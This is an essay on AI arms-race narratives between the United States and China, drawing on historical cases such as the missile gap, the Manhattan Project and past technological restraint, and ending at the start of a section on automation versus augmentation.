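Fear between two states can grow even when neither wants a fight. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are for defence, so it buys some too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up poorer and no safer.

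Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is mild when defence is easier than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then build fortresses without frightening anyone. It is severe when attackers have the advantage and the weapons look alike. Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attackers overall, but its peaceful and military uses do look alike. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the models inside are being used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks, and a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for an intruder.

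American export controls on chips may illustrate the dilemma. The Biden administration saw them as a way to stop China from gaining a dangerous advantage. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States tightens its controls and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

Stories about a race can start such a spiral if they change what each side expects of the other. Those expectations would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game that Katzke and Futerman describe, a state holds back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. A government that puts the chance at 30% will hold back. But if a false report persuades it that the chance is only 10%, it will race, and its rival will see this and race too.

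People who think the race narrative is accurate have a good reply, which Jervis also set out. A frightened rival and an aggressive one call for opposite policies. If Beijing is building up its AI out of fear, American talk of dominance will make it build faster. If Beijing means to dominate whatever Washington says, reassuring language will gain nothing and may encourage it, and the race narrative is a useful warning. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps suggests that acceleration could even help stability, because the ambiguous period before AGI may be the dangerous one, while Miles Brundage argues that racing leads developers to cut corners.

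The effects of a real race are hard to separate from the effects of talking about it, so the most useful evidence comes from races that people wrongly believed were happening.

### The missile gap

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two such cases, including the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022).

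In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. The next year, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the feared missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

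The gap was in America's favour. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND who had believed in the Soviet lead, later wrote that the National Intelligence Estimate of 1961 found four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. But the declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. On either figure, the projection of 500 was at least twenty times too high.

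The United States kept building anyway. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titans and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw most of this, said that year that the country would not have needed "as large a nuclear arsenal as we have today" if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Belfield and Ruhl add that the sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to react to an apparent attack.

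The false story explains less of this than they imply. President Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Kennedy's officials knew the missile gap was imaginary well before they settled on 1,000 Minutemen. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategist Desmond Ball attributed the size of the force largely to bargaining among the White House, the armed services and Congress. Kennedy had promised more missiles, which made it awkward to stop at a few hundred. The story probably affected how many missiles the Americans built, and how fast, but they would have built ICBMs without it.

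Historians and strategists also disagree about how far the American build-up drove the Soviet one. Khrushchev knew he was far behind, and in 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba partly to make up for it. By the end of the decade his successors had more than 1,000 ICBMs. This history fits the claim, quoted at the start of a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), that "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments and that arming "generated conflict rather than merely reflecting it". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, considers such accounts simplistic because they portray America's opponents as "benign cogs" that would stop if America did. The 1970s partly support the institute's view. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, while the Soviet Union carried on to about 1,500. But the Americans were by then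 fitting several warheads to each missile, so they had not really stopped arming.

Fear of Soviet missiles was a strong reason to fund the Corona spy satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960 and helped to show how few missiles there were. Later satellites let each side check that the other was keeping to arms agreements. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* similarly credits the space race with helping to bring about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, although the race also raised tensions.

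A sense of competition might lead to funding for AI safety in the same way. RAND lists managing large-scale AI risks as one of five races between nations, and suggests that a country that handles accidents well will have an advantage. The Trump administration's action plan, despite its talk of dominance, calls for research into making AI easier to understand and control, and for the government to test both American and foreign models. Fear of China can also lead companies to spend more on protecting their models from theft. None of this helps with the precautions that race talk threatens, which are those that would make a developer lose its lead.

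Khrushchev's bluff has a possible counterpart in AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible. Outsiders can't test a model that an army keeps to itself the way they can test one that a Chinese company has released.

### The race against a German bomb

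Belfield and Ruhl's other case began with a much more reasonable fear. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. Refugee scientists such as Leo Szilard thought Hitler must not be the only one with an atomic bomb. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against a full-scale effort. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry was short of materials and workers. That summer, the United States put its army in charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

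Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists, who knew little about the German programme, were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, but regret the lack of better intelligence. The project took up 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, brought forward the arrival of nuclear weapons and gave Soviet spies secrets to steal. The Lowy Institute insists that the race "really did matter", because the war would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. That is a good reason to have started the project. Even a modest chance of a German monopoly justified the expense, because a monopoly would have been so much worse than a wasted American effort.

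Fear of a German bomb was a poor reason to continue the Manhattan Project once the evidence changed. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Los Alamos laboratory because of that fear, learned at about the same time that Germany had given up. He resigned and left on Christmas Eve. American security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

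In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat explained why so few others left. He recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's head, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this four decades later, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

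Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the bomb in July. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that they went ahead even though uncertainty about a possible catastrophe remained.

Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the Manhattan Project began, but not why it continued. By the end of 1944 the project had huge factories and more than 100,000 workers, and the United States was still at war with Japan and had a new rival in the Soviet Union. This is an example of technological momentum, which makes correcting a false belief less effective once a project is well established. If American officials are wrong about China's plans for superintelligence, correcting them will do more good before companies and ministries have built projects around the mistake.

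### Giving up rules to win

Critics of the race narrative in AI are especially concerned about its use against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a legal scholar at Peking University, calls this use the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the view that gaining a month in the race does more for national security than removing any risk that oversight could remove, so a country should win first and write the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri leaves open whether there is a race, but argues that if there is one, giving up regulation could make a country more secure only if three assumptions held.

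The lead would have to last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months supports his point better than these percentages do. If American laboratories gain an advantage by dropping a safeguard, Chinese laboratories will probably match it within a year, and by then the safeguard may be hard to restore. But anyone who expects AI to take over AI research soon will reply that a seven-month lead could be enough.

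Regulation would also have to slow developers down a lot. Abiri says well-designed rules often speed them up, because companies hesitate to invest when they don't know what they will be liable for. Much of his evidence comes from environmental law, where a review of the research found that regulation generally had little effect on competitiveness. How far this applies to AI depends on the rule. A company can write and publish a safety plan while it trains its next model, but a three-month wait for a licence before each release would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead.

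Abiri's case has some internal tension, because a race would give nobody a reason to cut corners if safety required no sacrifices. He could answer that a rule binding every company removes the advantage of cutting corners, but an American rule does not bind Chinese companies.

Finally, the extra speed would have to add more security than deregulation removed. Abiri expects the reverse. He thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, later allow small groups to get help with biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they could not control. This is his strongest argument, because many of these dangers would come from American models, and an American rule can reduce them whatever China does, although it can do little about models from elsewhere.

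Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though he admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. In July 2023 the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, and Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". The final rules still required companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Chinese laboratories have stayed within about a year of American ones under these rules, so regulation does not always make a country fall behind.

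### When opponents of a rule invoke China

Abiri and an article in Transformer document many occasions on which Americans have cited competition with China to argue against regulation. The Transformer article draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The table lists four of these occasions and adds what happened to each rule.

| Rule | What its opponents said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
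| Limits on technology companies after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal (2018) | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restrictions in areas such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors" | Congress passed no general privacy law |
| President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | David Sacks said it "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
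| California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before release (2024) | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would "let China take the lead on AI" | The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it |
| State laws on AI in general (2025) | Supporters of a ten-year federal ban on such laws said America would otherwise lose the race | The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |

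These cases show that people used the argument, but they don't show that it worked. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

Some rules have passed regardless. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, had warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and later that month New York's governor signed a law similar to California's. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so the opposition may have weakened the rules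 without preventing them. Warnings about China were only part of that opposition, however.

People also invoke China to argue for rules. The Biden administration did so to justify export controls, as did Anthropic and OpenAI when they asked federal agencies to get better at assessing powerful models. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy analyst Samm Sacks told Transformer. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A warning deserves more scrutiny when the speaker profits from it, but it may still be sincere and true.

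### Testing the message on the public

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the rivalry behind it, because the researchers decide who reads what. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 and published it the next year in Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and divided them at random into four groups. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. Each of the others also read a short news article:

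- The first article urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The second warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

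Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, though Zhang and Dafoe do not explain what this is a percentage of. The article about staying ahead of China, the closest of the three to the race narrative, did not noticeably increase support for military AI or reduce support for cooperation. Most respondents also did not treat the two policies as alternatives, since the correlation between their answers was only −0.05.

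This gives Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh little support, but it is not a strong test of their claim. Even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of a further argument rather than of the idea of a race. Respondents also answered soon after reading one short article, whereas people in Washington have heard about the race for years.

In another part of the survey, each respondent rated AI research in either China or the United States. About 52% of those asked about China called its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States, though the United States was ahead by most measures. Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions, much as the missile gap had done.

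No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested race messages again. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close with an experiment on whether people prefer proposals for regulating AI that put safety before innovation, come from governments instead of companies and apply internationally. Its main hypotheses do not concern a race.

Recent polls show what Americans think about the competition, but not how talk of a race affects their opinions. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that many of them wanted the technology's benefits more than they wanted to beat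 a rival.

People can want their country to lead in AI and still want AI regulated. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. The firm found something similar in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 registered voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll with a similar result, although a group representing artists who want protection from AI paid for it. If race talk has held back regulation in the United States, it has probably done so by persuading officials and legislators, and nobody has tested its effect on them in an experiment.

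## Have societies ever turned down a valuable technology?

People who think it is pointless to regulate AI often say that nobody has ever held back a really useful technology. Barnett and colleagues defend a version of this claim that allows for obvious exceptions. They grant that Americans nearly gave up nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and dams could produce electricity about as well for nearly the same price. They also discount human cloning, because its benefits would come so slowly. In their view, the claim should be tested against technologies that have no substitute, such as the nuclear bomb, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to stop them.

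This substitutes test predicts that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute. Evidence against the prediction would be a case in which people gave up such a technology for more than a year or two, even though they believed in its advantage when they decided.

Technological restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology, or to delay it, although it is feasible and tempting. Turning down a valuable technology would be an extreme example, but milder ones are common. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research among the valuable technologies that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. She thinks people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against those choices are weaker than most of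 us assume.

### Gene splicing, cloning and edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The scientists who most wanted to use it were also the first to worry about it. A harmless gut bacterium given the wrong gene might cause cancer or resist antibiotics, and nobody knew how likely this was. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on.

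Many scientists protested against the pause in recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg (2004), *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. The pause lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and voted to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. In his foreword to the memoirs of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. The feared accidents never happened, and drug companies now use the technique to make insulin and vaccines.

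Barnett and colleagues can accept this case because they allow for delays, but it is more of a problem for anyone who thinks rivalry makes a pause impossible. Biologists compete fiercely to publish first, and a laboratory that ignored the seven-month pause could have gained a useful lead. The government later enforced the rules partly through funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal funding after he tried the technique on two patients in 1980 without permission. Berg also thought it mattered that scientists settled the question before an entrenched opposition could form. In 2004 he doubted that the same approach would work where people had money at stake or deep religious objections.

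Societies have avoided human cloning for much longer. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, a few fertility doctors and a religious sect, the Raëlians, said they would clone a person, and dozens of governments passed bans. The sect's company announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered proof. Barnett and colleagues are right that this case proves little. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, so a doctor trying the same method in women would have expected many failed pregnancies. Few people wanted a clone anyway, and infertile couples could use donated eggs or sperm.

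Heritable gene editing looks harder for them to explain. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. Grace points out that genetic changes to humans could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, and she says this happened without any explicit agreement to abstain. There was some agreement, though. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites a 1997 Council of Europe convention against changing the genes of descendants. Neither China nor the United States signed it.

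In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had secretly edited to make them resistant to HIV. China sent him to prison for three years, according to WYSU's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), and later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A government that saw gene editing as a race might have protected him instead.

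Interest in editing human embryos has since revived. In 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They repeated the call that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), because companies were trying to make the practice seem normal. In June 2026, after a laboratory at Columbia University had edited human embryos with a newer method, Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. By September 2026 a New York company, Origin Genomics, was testing its own method on cells. The company hopes to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks, Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

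*Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) gives the main reasons for waiting. Edits can land in the wrong place or reach only some of an embryo's cells, and couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested or use a donor. So heritable editing has so far fit the substitutes test after all. Nobody has yet had to turn down a safe edit that did something embryo testing cannot, such as giving a child an ability neither parent has.

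### Weapons that most states gave up

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975 and now has 188 members. It has no system for checking that they comply, partly because a biological weapons programme is harder to identify than a nuclear one (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

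The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. The convention is a weak example of restraint because one of its most powerful members ignored the ban for seventeen years.

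The Soviet Union broke the treaty banning germ weapons even though they offered no overwhelming advantage. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them, and the Soviets already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A state may therefore break a ban on a weapon it hardly needs if nobody can check. Imperiale and Casadevall find it reassuring that there was no documented biological attack by one state on another in the treaty's first fifty years, but the weapons' drawbacks may be part of the reason.

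Nuclear weapons are a better test, because no other weapon is nearly as powerful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas estimates in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden worked towards a bomb for about two decades and stopped in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

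Barnett and colleagues could answer that an American promise of protection substitutes for having one's own bomb. That explains South Korea's decision better than South Africa's, because South Africa had no nuclear ally. It gave up its bombs as the Cold War and white rule were ending. Several other things made restraint easier. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make, especially in secret. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors visit the places that handle them. Many governments also expected that if they built a bomb, their neighbours would too. North Korea built a bomb despite all this.

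The history of nuclear weapons supports Barnett and colleagues if they mean only that somebody will build a technology as powerful as the bomb, but they are wrong if they mean that most states able to build it will, since far fewer than half have done so.

*Paths Untaken* gives as its longest military example a ban on firearms that Japan's Tokugawa rulers supposedly kept up for 250 years. Many historians, however, describe a system of licences rather than a ban, and Japanese lords kept their guns. A real ban would be a counterexample to the substitutes test, because no other weapon could do what a gun did. The Tokugawa had also defeated their rivals at home and had little to fear from abroad, and Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

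### Supersonic aircraft, power stations and vaccines

In the 1960s the American, British, French and Soviet governments wanted a supersonic airliner, and more than twenty airlines reserved places in the queue for Boeing's. Congress stopped paying for the Boeing project in 1971, after protests about noise and doubts about the cost. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France finished Concorde, but only their national airlines bought it. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried them for about seven months.

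Interest in supersonic passenger flight is now returning. The American company Boom broke the sound barrier with a test aircraft in January 2025, and in June President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban. Barnett and colleagues could easily explain this history, because an ordinary jet took twice as long to cross the Atlantic but used far less fuel per passenger, and most travellers preferred the cheaper ticket.

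Restraint is more surprising when the benefits were very large. The research group AI Impacts, which Grace helped to found, runs a *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to collect cases where people held back from a technology that could have benefited them greatly because it might harm others. The following figures come from its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are accurate to a factor of ten at best.

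| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, especially after accidents |
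| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards would not approve them in time |

The cases in this table count against the view that large benefits always prevail. But a technology can benefit the world without tempting any particular company or government to pursue it. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. A COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer would have earned much more. Members of an ethics board had even less to gain, because people would have blamed them if a volunteer had died, while hardly anyone blames them for the patients who died waiting.

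The history of nuclear power also shows a weakness in the substitutes test, which is that a cheap substitute can be a result of restraint as well as a cause of it. At first, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of a nuclear plant by a steady fraction. From about 1970, regulation and protest raised building costs and left engineers with fewer plants to learn from. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Coal and gas now look like excellent substitutes partly because restraint kept nuclear power expensive.

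Grace's most striking example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, after vaccinated children in an early study developed rheumatic fever. Most people who die of strep A live in poor countries, so a vaccine was likely to save many lives without making much profit.

People sometimes neglect a valuable technology without meaning to. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. According to *Paths Untaken*, the English did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases suggest that a large benefit can go unclaimed for a long time, though neither is an example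 of restraint.

### When restraint failed

Barnett and colleagues cite three real historical failures, but only one closely resembles an attempt to turn down a technology.

Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship, but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Most of them wanted to keep the press, which they used to print their own laws and prayer books. Francis I of France did ban all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he suspended the ban within weeks. Censorship worked better in Spain and Italy, which stayed Catholic, although this was due more to the Inquisition than to licensing. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims did not run a press for books in Turkish until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans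 had banned it or whether readers and scribes preferred manuscripts.

Britain tried to keep its textile machines from other countries while its own manufacturers used them as fast as they could build them, so this was not a case of restraint. From the 1770s Parliament banned the export of many of these machines, and it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in Derbyshire, sailed for New York having memorized the designs, and within about two years he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the last of the bans in 1843. The episode is a warning to governments that hope to keep a technology from their rivals, as the United States does with advanced chips, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals could agree to leave a technology alone.

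The fight over encryption is the best of the three examples. In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, which made it illegal to export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and readers overseas scanned it into their computers. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials with a warrant listen in. Hardly anyone bought it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. In 2000 the government dropped most of the export controls.

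Encryption had every trait that makes a technology hard to restrain. Banks and online shops needed it immediately, it had no substitute, and anyone with a computer could copy it for free. Officials in Washington feared it, but most of the people who would have had to obey restrictions didn't share that fear.

### The technologies nobody remembers

Both sides collected cases to support an argument. AI Impacts looked for tempting technologies that people had turned down, and Barnett and colleagues looked for bans that had collapsed. Neither list can show how often restraint succeeds, just as lists of simultaneous inventions cannot show how many possible inventions nobody made.

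Maas argues that this bias mostly hides cases of successful restraint. People are more likely to remember a terrible weapon if someone built it. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States also planned cruise missiles with nuclear engines, and both superpowers looked into scattering radioactive dust over their enemies. People who hear of such projects tend to assume that they could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build them. *Paths Untaken* finds that the actual reasons for not building them varied, and included treaties, cost, rivalry between departments and, in a few cases, moral concern.

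This is a fair warning, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of counting every cancelled project as restraint, which makes restraint look far easier than it is. Some of the abandoned projects were bad ideas. Excalibur, a plan to shoot down missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, ran into severe technical problems. An aircraft with a nuclear reactor needed tons of shielding to protect its crew. A general who already had hundreds of ordinary hydrogen bombs had little use for Teller's giant one.

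In hindsight, believers in restraint can easily call an unbuilt technology valuable, and determinists can easily call it useless. A historian could avoid both errors by listing every new weapon that a defence ministry was considering in, say, 1960, recording how valuable its own analysts expected each to be, and only then checking which ones it built. If the ministry turned down many of the weapons its analysts rated highest, that would be evidence against the substitutes test.

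### How frontier AI compares

Even an unrepresentative set of cases can show what restraint depended on. Five conditions come up repeatedly.

| Condition | A case where it helped | A case where it was missing | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see a violation | Nuclear weapons | Soviet biological weapons | Partly met |
| Few people can make the technology | Gene splicing in 1974 | Encryption | Met at the frontier, but not a year behind it |
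| It needs an input that governments can control | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Met for now |
| Its advantage is doubtful | Supersonic airliners | Textile machinery | Not met, except perhaps for superintelligence |
| Rivals share the same fear | Heritable gene editing | The printing press | Partly met |

Of the conditions that make a technology easier to restrain, AI comes closest to meeting the need for controllable inputs. Nearly all the chips that train leading American models come from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's own chips still provide only a small fraction as much computing power. But chips are harder to control than plutonium, because millions are already in use for ordinary purposes and developers can rent them in other countries. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer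 needs.

Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from the outside what they are being used for. AI Impacts points out that it is obvious when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, but a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine. To tell the difference, an inspector would need access to the building or to the chips.

Only a handful of companies can train the best models, but their lead is short, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 showed. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. No government can recall those copies, just as the United States could not recall the encryption program PGP. Restraint by the leading companies can therefore delay new capabilities, but it cannot withdraw those already released.

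AI is hard to turn down mainly because of the advantage it offers. *Paths Untaken* notes that states have found it easier to give up projects that needed many years of uncertain work and had nothing to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, have a new product to sell every few months. Much of the profit would also go to the people who decide whether to develop AI, unlike the benefits of an early vaccine.

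Grace argues that if a superintelligent AI would probably destroy its owner along with everyone else, it is worthless to the owner, and there is no economic pressure to build it. She admits that this holds only if the people in charge believe the AI is that dangerous. They might also expect the harm to come late enough for them to enjoy the benefits first.

Fear of AI is widespread but uneven. Many American voters want stricter rules, but their government has been more eager to remove rules than to add them. As with gene splicing, some of the loudest warnings have come from researchers in the field, but Berg's colleagues gave theirs before an industry existed. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo among researchers could work now that so many people have built careers in AI. Such taboos can also be fragile. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major journal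 broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

Limits on AI may also need to be more effective than those on any earlier technology. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents half of them does half the good. AI Impacts argues that if one AI system could endanger the whole world, rules as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be enough. Similarly, having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is a great success, but having only nine uncontrolled superintelligences would still be a failure if any one of them could endanger the world.

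On this record, a permanent ban on all advanced AI would be close to unprecedented. Societies have much more often delayed a technology by a few years, or given up one dangerous version of it while keeping the rest, as biologists did in 1974 and most states have done with nuclear technology.

People can also create a substitute where none exists. Drago's example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for most of the twentieth century, but governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades until they could compete on price, and renewable sources now supply about a third of the world's electricity. This is differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or more beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones to change which arrive first. The effort was slow and has not yet removed the original problem, since the world burned more coal in 2024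 than in any previous year. For AI, the equivalent might be specialised systems that design drugs or check software but can do little else. They would be a weaker substitute than solar power, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whatever produces it, while many buyers want general AI because it can do jobs that nobody designed it for.

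## Could AI be built to work with people instead of replacing them?

People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to influence what it is used for. The insurer that bought a language model to write its letters could have spent the same money on a tool that finds relevant clauses and past decisions, so that its clerks could settle disputes that used to go to lawyers. Using AI to write the letters is automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person, while the search tool is an example of augmentation, in which a machine makes a person better at the task. Economists who think this choice matters say that technical change has a direction as well as a speed. If they are right, a government could affect how many people AI puts out of work without slowing its development.

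### How output can rise while wages fall

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard model of this choice, most accessibly in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it, and that share depends on how many of the tasks people do.

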